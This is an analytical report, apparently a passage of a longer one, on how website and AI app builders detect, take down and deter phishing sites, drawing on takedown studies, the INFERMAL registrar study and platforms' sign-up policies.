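Reducing false positives helps far more than catching the last 25 frauds. The review times in this table assume five minutes per alarm.

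| Result | 1% of honest sites flagged | 0.1% of honest sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent sites caught | 475 | 475 |
| Honest sites flagged | 995 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 83% |
| Time to review every alarm | About 120 hours | About 48 hours |

The result also depends on how common fraud is. If only 50 of the 100,000 sites were fraudulent, the better detector would catch about 48 of them and flag 100 honest sites, so only about a third of the sites it flagged would be fraudulent. A builder therefore can't rely on a detector's accuracy in a test where half of the pages were phishing. It has to test the detector on its own customers' sites, and again if a fraud campaign arrives or moves away.

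With the first detector, automatic removal would take down two honest sites for every fraudulent one, and few businesses would stay with a host that did this. Even the second detector would remove about 100 honest sites a day. Automatic removal makes more sense for combinations of features that honest customers almost never produce, such as a bank's logo above a form that sends card details to a Telegram account used by an earlier phishing site.

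When the evidence is weaker, the host can delay publication and ask for more information, or have a person review the site. Reviewing every alarm from the first detector would take about 15 people working eight-hour days. A second automatic check could reduce the work. If it kept 95% of the real frauds and cleared 90% of the false alarms, reviewers would receive about 451 frauds and 100 honest sites. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, whereas two detectors that both react to PayPal's logo, for example, would tend to flag the same honest shops.

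Daily scans cover old sites as well as new ones. If the host has a million live sites and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the first day's scan would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Most of the second day's false alarms would be for the same sites, so the host should record which sites a reviewer has cleared and not flag them again until something changes.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and owners need a way to correct them. According to the European Commission, EU law requires hosts to tell users when they remove or restrict content and to explain why. A useful notice would identify the page and the problem, so the bakery's owner could reply that the PayPal logo belongs to the checkout. It needn't list every signal the detector used, since that would mostly help offenders.

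Appeals are a poor measure of how many mistakes a host makes. Suppose it removed all 1,470 flagged sites in the first example and only a fifth of the honest owners appealed. It would restore 199 sites and might conclude that 14% of its removals were wrong, when the true figure was 68%. Publitas received no requests to restore anything it removed for phishing in 2025. Its decisions may all have been right, but a host can find that out only by checking a random sample of its removals, including those nobody disputed.

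## How fast are phishing sites taken down, and how fast must they be?

Outsiders reported more than half of the phishing cases in Vercel's published figures, so many phishing sites stay online until someone complains and the host responds. By then, most victims may already have visited. For a typical site, removing it within half an hour of the first detection would spare only about a third of the victims, and removing it after a day would spare hardly anyone. Slow takedown still helps somewhat, because a few sites stay online for weeks and collect data the whole time.

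### When victims arrive

Phishing pages often load a logo or script directly from the website they imitate, and some send the victim to the real site afterwards. Either way, the imitated company's servers receive a request that includes the address of the phishing page. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used these requests in *Sunrise to Sunset* to measure traffic to phishing sites that imitated one large financial company between October 2018 and September 2019. They matched the requests to known phishing addresses and excluded visits from automated scanners. If a visitor's browser still had a cookie from the real site, the company could link the visit to a customer's account.

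The researchers counted as victims only customers whose accounts an attacker later entered or used for a fraudulent transaction. On average, the first victim visited a site 8 hours and 44 minutes before it appeared on a list of phishing addresses, and the last visited 12 hours and 26 minutes afterwards, so the average attack lasted about 21 hours. Just over 62% of victims had visited by the time the site was listed.

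The number of victims a takedown prevents depends on the point from which takedown time is measured. The estimates in this table assume that victims arrive at a steady rate before detection and at a slower steady rate after it. The figures are approximate because offenders send emails in bursts, which makes real arrivals less even.

| Time until removal | Victims spared, counting from the first victim | Victims spared, counting from detection |
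|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 36% |
| 3 hours | 78% | 28% |
| 6 hours | 57% | 19% |
| 24 hours | Almost none | Almost none |

On these estimates, half of the victims arrive within about seven hours of the first one, before the average site is on any list. Victims complain too late to change this, since the first complaint about a phishing email in the same study came an average of 9.6 hours after the emails started going out. A check at publication has a better chance of catching a site in time, because visits that were probably the attackers' own tests began about an hour before the first victim arrived.

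Browser warnings protect some people between detection and removal. Oest and colleagues estimated that attacks were 72% as effective an hour after detection as before it, and 44% as effective after two hours. The figure fell below 10% after about seven hours. A takedown would have protected the people who became victims after detection despite these warnings. Some visitors had no warnings to rely on, because Samsung's browser, which accounted for 8% of visits by known customers, apparently had no phishing protection at the time.

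The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of visits by known customers, a concentration that the averages don't show. Free subdomains made up only 0.79% of the phishing addresses, but three of the 20 largest campaigns used them. One drew 49,627 visits from known customers in one day, and another drew about 102,600 over 56 days. Removal after 24 hours would have been too late for the first but might have prevented most visits to the second. A host can see how many people are visiting each reported site, so it can deal with the busiest first.

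Removing a phishing site doesn't undo the theft of a login, but there is often time to protect the victim's account. Fraudulent transactions came an average of five days after the victim visited the site, although the earliest came in less than an hour. The researchers gave the financial company records of tens of thousands of visits so that it could secure its customers' accounts. A builder that finds stolen logins in a project's database could alert the imitated company before deleting the project.

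These estimates all come from phishing against one company, and the method covered only about 39% of the known phishing hostnames that imitated it. Attacks on parcel customers or a single firm's employees may run faster or slower. The estimates are most useful for comparing response times and less reliable as predictions for any particular site on Lovable.

### Takedown in 2007 and 2008

In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) first measured how long it took hosts to remove phishing sites, which banks were already asking them to do. They visited reported sites twice an hour for eight weeks. The 1,695 ordinary phishing sites stayed online for a mean of 62 hours after the report and a median of 20 hours. The mean was much higher because a few sites stayed up far longer, one of them for more than 17 weeks. The researchers counted one gang separately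 because it could move its sites between hacked computers as hosts shut them down. Its domains had a median lifetime of 55 hours.

On some servers, anyone could read the visitor statistics or even the stolen details. Moore and Clayton used these data to estimate that a typical site caught 18 people if the host removed it within a day of the report, and eight more for each further day. The daily figures came from only 20 sites, and the estimate excludes obvious fakes, which made up about half of the details people entered. One imitation of PayPal, on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority, was still getting a steady stream of responses after a month and a half.

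Free web hosts varied widely in how fast they removed phishing pages. The median was just under seven hours at Yahoo and 38 hours at by.ru, a Russian host. On average, pages on all five free hosts in the comparison came down faster than the ordinary phishing sites, probably because the hosts could delete a page without upsetting a paying customer.

Hosts also removed phishing sites faster once they had experience with them. Phishing sites began to appear on the Italian host alice.it in April 2007, but it removed none until early May. After that it acted much faster. Removals of domain names ending in .hk and .cn followed the same pattern. Lovable may have gone through a similar stage in 2025, in the months before it introduced fraud screening.

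These lifetimes were longer than the few hours that commercial takedown firms said they needed. In 2008, Moore and Clayton found one reason, which Clayton summarised in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The firms, which banks hired to get phishing sites removed, didn't tell one another about the sites they found, so a firm might never hear of a fake page for its own client that another firm had discovered. Sites that the bank's own firm didn't know about lasted about five days longer, and those it learned of late lasted about two days longer. Using a rough model of losses and data from just two firms, Moore and Clayton estimated that the delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

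They proposed in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* that the firms exchange raw lists of suspected addresses, from which each could pick out the sites imitating its own clients. Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown firm Cyveillance, objected in a comment on the earlier post that finding phishing sites takes expensive staff and technology, and that firms that had to give their results to weaker competitors would invest in something else. The objection is plausible, although Cyveillance had an interest in keeping its lists private.

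Builders can act on a report from anyone, whichever firm the bank has hired, so they don't have to wait for the firms to settle this. Moore and Clayton guessed that the neglected sites came down only because of reports sent directly to internet providers.

### How long phishing sites last now

In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses for five months, checking them every half hour. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from banks, internet providers and security firms. After appearing on APWG's list, the sites lasted a mean of 54 hours and a median of about five and a half hours.

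The mean has barely changed since 2007, while the median has fallen from 20 hours. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different lists and different rules for deciding when a site was down. But it suggests that the typical site now disappears sooner, while a minority still last for days or weeks.

Not all of these disappearances were takedowns. Lee and colleagues counted a site as gone after three consecutive failed visits, and about 3% of the sites later came back. Among the ten most imitated brands, 67% of the sites disappeared because their hostname stopped working and 27% because the page was missing. A registrar or host could have caused either, but so could an offender who had finished with the site. Fake pages for USPS, the American postal service, had a median life of 1.8 hours after listing, compared with 8.7 hours for imitations of Facebook. Lee and colleagues suggest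 that parcel scams are fast, aggressive campaigns. If the offenders plan to leave within two hours, a host that responds the next day has no effect on them.

The study also starts measuring late, when APWG lists a site. Lee and colleagues treat the time before listing as minimal and cite *Sunrise to Sunset* in support, but *Sunrise to Sunset* found a gap of nearly nine hours, during which most of the victims arrived. Adding nine hours to the newer median gives about 14 hours from the first victim to the site's disappearance. Almost 80% of the victims would have come by then, based on the estimates in the table above. This is only a rough guide because it combines two different collections of sites.

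*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer average of 11.5 days between detection and the end of a domain's registration, based on 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. A domain can remain registered after its host has deleted the phishing page, so this measures how long registrars and registries take rather than how long victims are at risk. The study excluded website builders' domains, so the result applies to sites on custom domains. A builder that hosts such a site can take it offline without waiting for the registrar.

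### FreePhish: 31,405 addresses on 17 website builders

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022) is the study closest to AI app builders. It covers 17 free services, including Weebly, Wix, Google Sites and WordPress, most of which let people build a page without writing code. The main results come from a later version of the paper and cover November 2022 to May 2023, before the current AI app builders became popular. But sites on those builders' free subdomains have the same kind of address as the sites in the study.

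The researchers built FreePhish, which checked new posts on Twitter and Facebook every ten minutes for links to sites on these services. A classifier examined each site's address and code for signs of phishing, such as a login form, a brand name or an attempt to hide the builder's banner. It was 97% accurate in a test on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate sites. FreePhish found 31,405 phishing addresses, which imitated 109 organisations.

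FreePhish reported each address to the builder and the social network, with a screenshot and the name of the imitated organisation. It then kept checking whether the site was still online and whether four blocklists had added it. The researchers didn't report the sites to the blocklists, to see which ones the lists found without help. For comparison, they followed 31,405 self-hosted phishing sites (those not on a free builder's domain) from the same two social networks.

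| Response | Sites on free builders | Median time | Self-hosted sites | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by Google Safe Browsing | 18.4% | 6 h 1 min | 74.2% | 51 min |
| Listed by APWG's eCrimeX | 32.9% | 8 h 54 min | 47.9% | 4 h 26 min |
| Listed by OpenPhish | 11.7% | 13 h 20 min | 30.5% | 2 h 21 min |
| Listed by PhishTank | 4.1% | 7 h 11 min | 17.4% | 2 h 30 min |
| Removed by the host | 29.4% | 9 h 43 min | 77.5% | 3 h 47 min |

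Google Safe Browsing matters most to the public because Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use it for their warnings. It flags a smaller share of phishing sites hosted on builders than of self-hosted ones, but the paper's numbers conflict on how much smaller. The paper gives a total of 18.4% for builder-hosted sites, while its results for individual builders work out to about 45%. Both figures are well below the 74.2% for self-hosted sites.

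Lee and colleagues later found that Google's list included only 18.4% of all the sites they collected, and most of those were already offline when Google added them. Google's measured coverage evidently depends heavily on where researchers get their addresses.

### Why outside tools missed the sites

One reason is that a new phishing page on any of the 17 builders left no entry in the public logs where issuers record new HTTPS certificates. Investigators search these logs for names that resemble a bank's or a parcel company's. A new self-hosted site normally needs its own certificate, so its name appears there, but the builders covered their customers' sites with a certificate they already had.

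The builders' domains were also old. Many detectors treat a recently registered domain as suspicious, since offenders often buy one shortly before an attack. In a sample of 4,656 phishing pages on free builders, the median domain age was 13.7 years, because the pages used the builders' own domains, compared with 71 days for self-hosted phishing sites. Most of the builders also gave customers a .com address, which people tend to trust more than addresses with cheaper endings.

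Investigators using search engines would have found few of these phishing pages. Google had indexed only 4.1% of the 25,200 phishing addresses in an earlier collection from the same builders. It doesn't index pages that no other site links to, and 44.7% of the pages contained a tag to keep them out of search results.

Some sites also had little for a scanner to recognise. About 14% had no field for a password or other personal information. On Google Sites, 539 addresses showed a button that led to a phishing page elsewhere. Others displayed an outside page inside a frame or started a malicious download. On Weebly, the code of phishing and legitimate pages was typically 79% alike because both used the company's templates.

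### How quickly each builder responded

The table shows nine of the 17 services. The median times cover only the sites that the service removed.

| Service | Phishing addresses | Removed | Median time to removal | Listed by Google Safe Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weebly | 7,031 | 58.6% | 1 h 39 min | 60.1% |
| 000webhost | 5,934 | 59.0% | 45 min | 68.0% |
| Blogspot | 3,156 | 8.5% | 6 h 51 min | 22.3% |
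| Wix | 2,338 | 64.6% | 2 h 16 min | 43.7% |
| Google Sites | 2,247 | 7.8% | 12 h 22 min | 25.0% |
| SharePoint | 2,181 | 7.6% | 5 h 7 min | 16.7% |
| Firebase | 1,416 | 7.2% | 14 h 15 min | 42.7% |
| GitHub Pages | 942 | 9.2% | 20 h 34 min | 58.1% |
| WordPress | 786 | 5.1% | 20 h 50 min | 11.0% |

Weebly, 000webhost and Wix together removed about 60% of the phishing addresses on their services, while the other 14 services removed about 10%. SharePoint's median removal time was five hours, but that covers only the sites it removed, and it left more than 90% online.

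The three fastest services also replied to and followed up on between 65% and 83% of the reports they received, and they closed the offenders' accounts as well as removing the sites. WordPress, Firebase and SharePoint sent no reply. Zoho Forms followed up on 70% of its reports but removed only about 25% of the sites.

The pages themselves may explain part of the difference. Many of the pages with only a button, frame or download were on Google Sites, Blogspot and SharePoint, and a reviewer could easily mistake such pages for harmless ones. That may also be why Google's own blocklist covered a smaller share of the phishing on Google Sites and Blogspot than on Weebly. This can't explain the whole difference, because Saha Roy and colleagues sent a screenshot and the imitated organisation's name with each report, and most services still left most of the sites online.

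In 2007 free hosts removed phishing sites faster than ordinary hosts did, but in this study they were slower. A self-hosted phishing site usually depends on both a host and a registrar, and either can take it offline. On a free subdomain, only the builder can remove one customer's site without affecting the others, so there may be nobody else to ask if the builder ignores a report.

### What hosts promise and achieve today

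On its help page *Phishing/Fraud Report*, Lovable promises to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours and to prioritize active phishing. The page doesn't make clear whether the 24 hours start with the report or with the confirmation. On the average site in *Sunrise to Sunset*, the last victim came about 12 hours after detection, so a takedown that took the full 24 hours would be too late. Lovable may usually act much faster, since 24 hours is only the limit it promises.

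Cloudflare says its median time to act on reports of phishing it hosted fell from 3.4 days in the first half of 2024 to under an hour in the second half, after it automated most of the work. If those reports arrived as soon as someone detected the site, the faster response would spare about a third of the victims in a typical case, up from almost none. It would spare fewer in the half of cases that took longer than the median.

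Less information is available about Vercel. In July 2025, more than a year after people could first use v0 to make websites, Vercel and Okta were still working on a channel for reporting abuse of the tool.

Takedown firms also try to get a site blocked while they wait for the host to remove it. Netcraft's *The Ultimate Guide to Domain Takedown Services in 2026* recommends sending block requests to browsers, mail filters and network operators. Netcraft sells this service, but the advice fits the independent evidence. Blocking can take effect within minutes or hours even when a host is slow, but pages on free builders also need to be removed because blocklists miss so many of them.

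### What a useful report contains

Lovable asks people reporting a fraudulent site to email its address, a description of the problem and evidence such as screenshots. A company whose brand has been copied should also send the address of its real website and proof that it owns the brand. The reviewer can then compare the two sites without having to identify the company.

A report that contains only a URL often isn't enough, because the reviewer may not see what the victim saw. Eight of the 20 largest campaigns in *Sunrise to Sunset* created a separate path for each visitor's IP address, so a URL copied from the victim's browser may not work for anyone else. The original link from the email or text message is more useful, together with any URLs the browser was redirected through.

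An abuse report is more useful if it also includes when the page appeared, in which country, and whether the visitor used a phone or a computer, so that a reviewer can try to reproduce the visit. Several of the phishing sites showed anyone who failed their checks a false notice that the host had suspended the domain. A reviewer who believed the notice would close the case while victims were still entering their passwords. An app builder can avoid this mistake by checking its own records to see whether it has suspended the project.

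Members of the public can easily complain by email, but email works badly for large numbers of reports because someone has to pick out the site's address, find the project and notice that 40 messages concern the same site. A form with separate fields lets the host do this automatically. Security firms need an API, which lets their software send reports directly and check what happened to them. Saha Roy and colleagues had to program a browser to fill in web forms because none of the services they reported to offered an API. Cloudflare now has both a form and an API.

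Hosts can save more time by acting faster on reports from senders with a record of accuracy. Suppose a bank's security team has sent 500 reports and 498 were correct. The host could immediately hide the next page the team reports and review it afterwards, but check a report from an unknown sender before acting. Oest and colleagues recommend reporting channels of this kind between vetted organisations, partly because members could share more evidence than a public form collects. The host would still have to keep measuring each reporter's accuracy and give the site's owner a quick way to object, since a trusted reporter can make mistakes or have its account stolen.

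A builder should also send reports, particularly when it removes a redirector. The site that the redirector led to is probably still online at another host, and other redirectors may lead there. Reporting the site's address to that host and to the blocklists could also protect people who arrive through those redirectors.

Removing the redirector alone is still worthwhile, because offenders can't change the link in an email they have already sent. They can replace the destination within minutes, and Lee and colleagues saw one Instagram campaign change its destination nine times in 24 hours. But once the builder removes the page behind the emailed link, anyone who clicks it later can't reach the phishing site.

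### Why not block the builder's whole domain?

A blocklist operator could save a lot of work by listing lovable.app itself instead of each phishing site under it. That one entry would block every new phishing page there from its first minute, including the pages that current tools miss. It would also block every legitimate shop, booking page and school project, and their owners couldn't get unblocked by changing their own sites. The roughly 159,000 Lovable projects in Crissy Field's study give some idea of how many sites one entry could affect.

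The trade-off is different for a single employer. A company whose staff never need lovable.app pages might reasonably have its mail filter hold messages that link to them. This would occasionally delay a message from a supplier who uses Lovable, but the company can allow that supplier's address. A browser maker doesn't know which pages each of its users needs and can't make exceptions for each of them.

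Blocklists can avoid much of the harm by treating each subdomain as a separate website. The public suffix list, which Lee and colleagues used to help distinguish hosted phishing sites from self-hosted ones, records domains under which unrelated people can have their own addresses. A builder can ask for its domain to be added, so that security software can avoid treating a phishing page on one subdomain as evidence against legitimate sites on others. The builder can also speed up the blocking of individual sites by sending each confirmed phishing address to the main blocklists when it removes the site, so that people still get a warning if the page comes back.

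## Do sign-up checks, payment and limits deter repeat offenders?

Losing a phishing site is a minor setback for an offender who can open another account and build a replacement in five minutes. A single fraud may need only one site, but large-scale fraud needs a steady supply, because hosts keep removing sites and blocklists keep blocking them. Sign-up checks, charges and limits therefore have to make the hundredth site harder or more expensive to build, as well as the first, but on many builders the hundredth account is as easy to open as the first.

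### What it takes to open an account

Netcraft examined a handful of builders and found that their identity checks were inconsistent. Some asked only for an email address. Several of the larger ones refused addresses from well-known temporary-inbox services, but most accepted free Gmail or Proton Mail accounts, which an offender can also open for a single use. Paid plans don't necessarily reveal who the customer is either, because offenders can pay with prepaid cards bought in a shop.

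Lovable's *Create an account*, a help page from May 2026, offers a free account to anyone with an email address. New users don't have to provide a phone number, card or identity document to start building. Lovable may still check them in ways they don't notice. In 2025 it told Proofpoint that it planned to add more protections that autumn to identify fraudulent accounts and block malicious users. The free credits limit how much an offender can build, but Lovable lets customers publish from the publishing dialog even with no credits left.

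Other technology companies ask for more. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* requires new Claude users to enter a code sent to their phone. GitLab's *Identity verification* describes checks that increase with the user's risk. Everyone confirms an email address, medium-risk users also confirm a phone number, and high-risk users may have to add a credit card, which GitLab doesn't charge. GitLab also refuses any phone number or card that belongs to a banned user, so that user can't reuse it to verify new accounts.

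A builder that verifies phone numbers by texting a code to everyone who asks could end up paying criminals. Okta's *Wide-scale, opportunistic SMS pumping attacks target customer sign-up pages* describes fraudsters who open accounts in bulk to trigger text messages to expensive numbers, then share the proceeds with the phone companies involved. Asking only riskier users for a phone number, as GitLab does, would reduce the cost.

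### What the INFERMAL study found about domain registrars

The best evidence on deterrence comes from research on domain registrars, which, like AI app builders, supply strangers with cheap, disposable addresses. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examines why phishers favour some registrars over others. The research firm KOR Labs conducted the study for ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

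The researchers began with 534,000 phishing URLs that appeared on three blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. To select domains that phishers had bought themselves rather than hacked legitimate sites, they kept only domains registered in the 90 days before listing and suspended within a month after it. They had price and service data for 14,474 of these domains, from 31 registrars, and compared them with about 15,400 legitimate domains registered over the same period.

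The team collected 73 features of the registrars and the domain endings they sold, such as .com or .shop. These included prices, payment methods, free extras, identity checks and the speed of suspension. To test the checks, the researchers opened accounts with invalid contact details and tried to add names such as "facebook-login-page" to the shopping basket. Of the 31 registrars, 26 sent a confirmation email, but only six checked that a phone number worked.

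The table gives results from two statistical models. The first estimated how the number of phishing domains varied across 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending. The second used 29,890 malicious and legitimate domains to estimate which features made a domain more likely to be malicious.

| Feature | Number of phishing domains | Odds that a domain is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Each $1 of discount | 49% higher | 1.3% higher |
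| Each $1 off the registration price | About 7% higher | No clear difference |
| Free web hosting | 88% higher | No clear difference |
| Software access for registering domains or creating accounts | 401% higher | No clear difference |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | 30% higher | No clear difference |
| Email or phone checked before purchase | 70% lower | No clear difference |
| Restrictions on who can register | 63% lower | 19% lower |

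The 401% figure may partly reflect the size of each registrar, which the first model didn't include. A large registrar that lets customers register domains through software may attract more phishers simply because it attracts more customers of every kind, so the figure doesn't show that removing software access would prevent four fifths of the abuse. The second model avoids this problem by comparing malicious domains with legitimate ones, and in that comparison the difference is no longer clear. The tools that phishers used for bulk registration also seem to matter in different ways, since a larger allowance for searching many names at once went with very slightly less phishing.

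The second model covered only 38 registrars, so it could have missed real effects. Its estimate for email and phone checks, for example, is compatible with anything from 18% lower odds of abuse to 28% higher. Discounts and restrictions are the only features clearly associated with abuse in both models.

Some of the other estimates probably reflect differences between registrars that the researchers didn't measure. For example, registrars that gave away HTTPS certificates had 81% fewer phishing domains, although free certificates should, if anything, help phishers. The result for free hosting is also based on little data, as only 254 of the malicious registrations came with that offer.

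Phishers tended to buy cheap domains. According to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), malicious domains cost an average of $4.71 and legitimate ones $8.62. Nearly half of the malicious ones cost $2 or less. But someone apparently chose usps.bar at a listed price of $69, and Nosyk and colleagues suggest that price matters less to offenders with plenty of stolen cards or cryptocurrency. A lot of abuse also continues despite small charges. Rose and Aaron (2026) told ICANN's board in *Submission of Interisle research report* that, in Interisle's analysis, 10% of domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com were already on security blocklists.

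The evidence on identity checks is also weaker than the 63% figure suggests. ICANN attributes that figure to identity verification, registration delays and checks on business customers. In the study, however, the figure covers a combined measure of 14 restrictions, including local residence and membership of a profession. One was an identity document, and none was a delay. ICANN also points out that Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require identity checks, yet .dk has little abuse while .cn remains among the most abused domain endings, so it evidently matters how well the checks are done.

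### Would the same controls work on a builder?

An offender who buys a domain name from a registrar still needs a page and hosting, whereas an app builder can supply all three for free. The cheapest malicious domain in INFERMAL cost $0.78, so the study can't show what would happen if a free builder began to charge. Introducing a $1 fee could have more effect than raising a price from $4 to $5, because offenders would then need a working payment method. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research in which domain endings available for free had 331 times as many phishing domains as those that charged a fee, but the endings may have differed in other ways.

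The study also recorded what each registrar offered, not what each customer used, so a phisher may have bought a domain by hand from a registrar that offered software access. Comparing registrars shows which ones phishers prefer, but not how many phishers would give up if every registrar became stricter. Registrars also have contractual duties that app builders lack.

Unlike a domain registrar, an app builder can see the page a user makes, so it can ask for more information only from new users who have just made, say, a login form with a bank's name on it. The identity restrictions INFERMAL studied applied to everyone who wanted a particular kind of domain, so its results may underestimate what a more selective check could achieve.

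App builders also need to be careful with discounts. In late 2026, Lovable began giving customers one domain free for the first year, excluding .com, after they upgrade to a paid plan and pay for it. Lovable's cheapest plan costs $25, so the offer is a poor bargain for a phisher who could buy a domain elsewhere for $2. Free domains for unpaid accounts would be much riskier.

### When does another site stop paying?

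An offender's profit from each fraudulent site is the money it brings in minus the cost of the account and other expenses. If one account can publish several of these sites, the offender can divide the account's cost among them.

To compare the controls, suppose a fake parcel site brings in $50 over an average attack of about 21 hours, and the offender spends $20 sending messages, $8 on labour and $2 on an account for one site. These figures are invented. The table assumes that victims arrive at the rates estimated from *Sunrise to Sunset*, so a site that lasts half as long still gets about 68% of them. The table's $20 fee matches the monthly price of Vercel's paid plan in Hackread's *Hackers Exploit Vercel GenAI to Mass-Produce Convincing Phishing Sites*.

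| Situation | Revenue per site | Account cost per site | Other costs | Profit per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | $2 | $28 | $20 |
| Account cost doubles | $50 | $4 | $28 | $18 |
| Site lasts half as long | $34 | $2 | $28 | $4 |
| Extra $20 fee, one site per account | $50 | $22 | $28 | $0 |
| Extra $20 fee, ten sites per account | $50 | $2.20 | $28 | $19.80 |

Doubling the cost of a cheap account makes almost no difference. The $20 fee removes all the profit, but only if the builder closes the account after the first fraudulent site. If an offender gets ten sites out of the account, the fee has little effect because it comes to $2 per site.

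Fast removal makes other controls more effective. In the baseline case, the offender can spend up to $22 on an account before losing money. If sites last half as long, that amount falls to $6. A builder that finds the sites quickly could therefore deter this offender with a fairly small charge, or with a phone check that costs a few dollars to pass.

INFERMAL seems to contradict this, since it found almost no relationship between suspension speed and the amount of phishing. But its malicious domains typically lasted only about an hour after listing, and most victims would already have visited by then. Halving that hour would spare only 2% or 3% of victims. The study also excluded domains that stayed up for more than a month, so it can't show whether the slowest registrars attract more phishers.

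The fee is a much weaker deterrent when each site earns more. If each site brought in $500, the $20 fee would reduce the profit only from $470 to $450. Fees and account limits are therefore more likely to discourage mass-produced parcel scams than a targeted attack on one company's payroll department. Using a stolen card weakens the fee further, because the cardholder pays it, at least until the bank reverses the charge.

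### Limits after sign-up

A cap on new accounts might allow one public site in the first week and more after a month without complaints. Someone who wants a hundred sites that week would need a hundred accounts. The cap helps only if each account requires something scarce, such as a phone number that no other account has used.

At least one registrar appears to trust older accounts more. It refused to let a new account add domain names containing famous brands to the basket, but Nosyk and colleagues could still add them from an older account. A rule like this makes established accounts more attractive to steal. Lovable now checks customers' passwords against known leaks and makes customers replace leaked ones, which should make accounts harder to steal.

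Removing a risky feature from free accounts can work better than filtering its use. The database service Supabase found that offenders were using free projects to send phishing through its automatic account emails. It tried limiting the number of emails, blocking suspicious words, and using software to disable offending projects, but offenders got around each measure within days, according to Supabase's *Changes to Email Template Customisation on Free Tier* (2026). In June 2026 it restricted how customers could rewrite the emails on free projects, with exemptions for existing projects. Legitimate apps can still use the standard wording to confirm a new user's address, but that wording is of little use to someone imitating a bank.

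A builder could treat forms in a similar way. Few honest shops need to collect card numbers themselves, because a payment firm such as Stripe can do it for them. The firm will usually also check who the merchant is. A builder could therefore let unverified customers connect a payment firm but not publish their own card-number fields. Login forms are harder to restrict because many honest apps need them, but unverified customers could have visitors sign in through Google instead, so that the app never receives a password. Neither rule would stop redirectors, which send visitors on to a scam page hosted elsewhere.

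Business identity checks would be more useful against fake shops. An app builder could ask anyone selling goods for a company registration or a verified payment account. A bakery could probably provide either, but someone selling a few handmade bags may have no registered company, so a payment account would be the fairer requirement. An offender can also register a company, but would have to register a new one after each ban.

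A delay before the first public address would give the builder time to scan the site and review the account. While waiting, a newcomer could use Lovable's invitation-only setting to show the site to friends or a client. But a patient offender can prepare many accounts in advance, and all of them would be ready at once after the first day's wait. A delay works best if it starts when the customer submits the finished site and the builder uses the time to check it.

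Visible badges barely inconvenience honest users, but they probably deter few offenders. Free Lovable sites carry one, and Netlify began adding a badge to new free projects on 19 August 2026. A careful visitor might wonder why a bank's login page carries a website builder's name. However, paying customers of both companies can remove the badge, and visitors can hide Netlify's. Netlify's badge opens a card that invites visitors to build their own site. Adding a link to that card for reporting fraud would be more useful than showing the name alone.

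Limits on remixing also do little to hinder an offender, because generating a new page is so easy. Records of who copied what are more useful, since they help the builder trace related sites.

### Connecting an offender's accounts

If a builder bans one account without recognising the next, the offender can open each replacement as easily as the last. Once the builder links the accounts, the offender needs a new phone number, card or device each time, and perhaps a new destination for the stolen data. A builder can check for reuse of all of these, but some matches are more reliable than others. A Telegram channel that receives stolen data from two accounts is strong evidence that they are connected, but two accounts used on the same computer may belong to sisters, or to strangers in a public library.

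Identity documents can provide a strong link between an account and a person. TeamDay's *Identity Verification* (2026), an announcement from a small AI company, offers $20 in credits to users who submit an identity document and a selfie. Each document works only once across all accounts, so someone who wants a hundred free allowances needs a hundred documents with matching faces. Users who don't want to send a document can decline the credits.

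Code is a less reliable sign of abuse when customers can copy one another's projects. In May 2026, Lovable took action against a large operation abusing its credit system. Some of the affected customers admitted breaking the rules, for example by buying credits from third parties, while others were surprised. Lovable's rules also covered remixes of projects that had broken the rules, so a customer could be penalized for copying one. Lovable restored the affected projects once but warned that it wouldn't do so again.

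The case concerned unpaid use rather than phishing, but a fraud team could make the same mistake. If a student remixes a delivery tracker that turns out to be a phishing template, the shared code is reason to inspect the student's copy, but not enough reason to close the account. If the copy also sends card numbers to the original offender, the builder should take the page down immediately and ask the student what happened.

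### What honest users lose

Every sign-up check excludes some legitimate users. GitLab lists 15 countries and territories where its phone verification is unavailable, including Bangladesh, Indonesia and Pakistan, and 21 more where it may not work. GitLab suggests using a credit card or contacting support instead, but many people in those countries have no credit card. An older version of Anthropic's rules, *Why do I need to verify my phone number?*, did not allow landlines or internet phone numbers, even for people who had no other number.

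Offering several ways to qualify would exclude fewer people. Zavu's *Sending limits* describes a messaging service that raises a customer's daily limits once they verify an identity document, add a payment card, pay a deposit or subscribe to a paid plan. An app builder could also accept a recommendation from an established customer or a short review by staff. Offenders will choose the easiest option, so the builder would need to track how much fraud comes from accounts that qualified each way.

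A platform can also ask fewer people for proof of identity. Netlify's *Shipping with integrity* describes a system that scores how trustworthy a free user's connection appears and asks for proof only from the accounts it flags. Flagged users used to have to contact support, but they can now verify themselves and continue.

Asking only risky accounts for a document can drive away far fewer honest customers. Suppose 100,000 people open accounts in a month, 1,000 of them offenders, and 5% of honest people give up when asked for a document. Asking everyone would lose 4,950 honest customers. If the builder instead asked only 5,000 people flagged by a risk score, including 800 of the offenders, it would lose 210 honest customers and leave 200 offenders unchecked.

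Risk scores can also block legitimate users, who may not know why. In *Publish wizard stuck in infinite loop*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of its AI Studio app builder describe being unable to publish. One reported in October 2026 that Google blocked an update to an existing app with the message "Suspicious activity detected", even though the app worked in preview. The user stopped trying for fear of setting off more restrictions. The cause may have been a software fault rather than a fraud check, but the message gave an honest customer no way to fix the problem.

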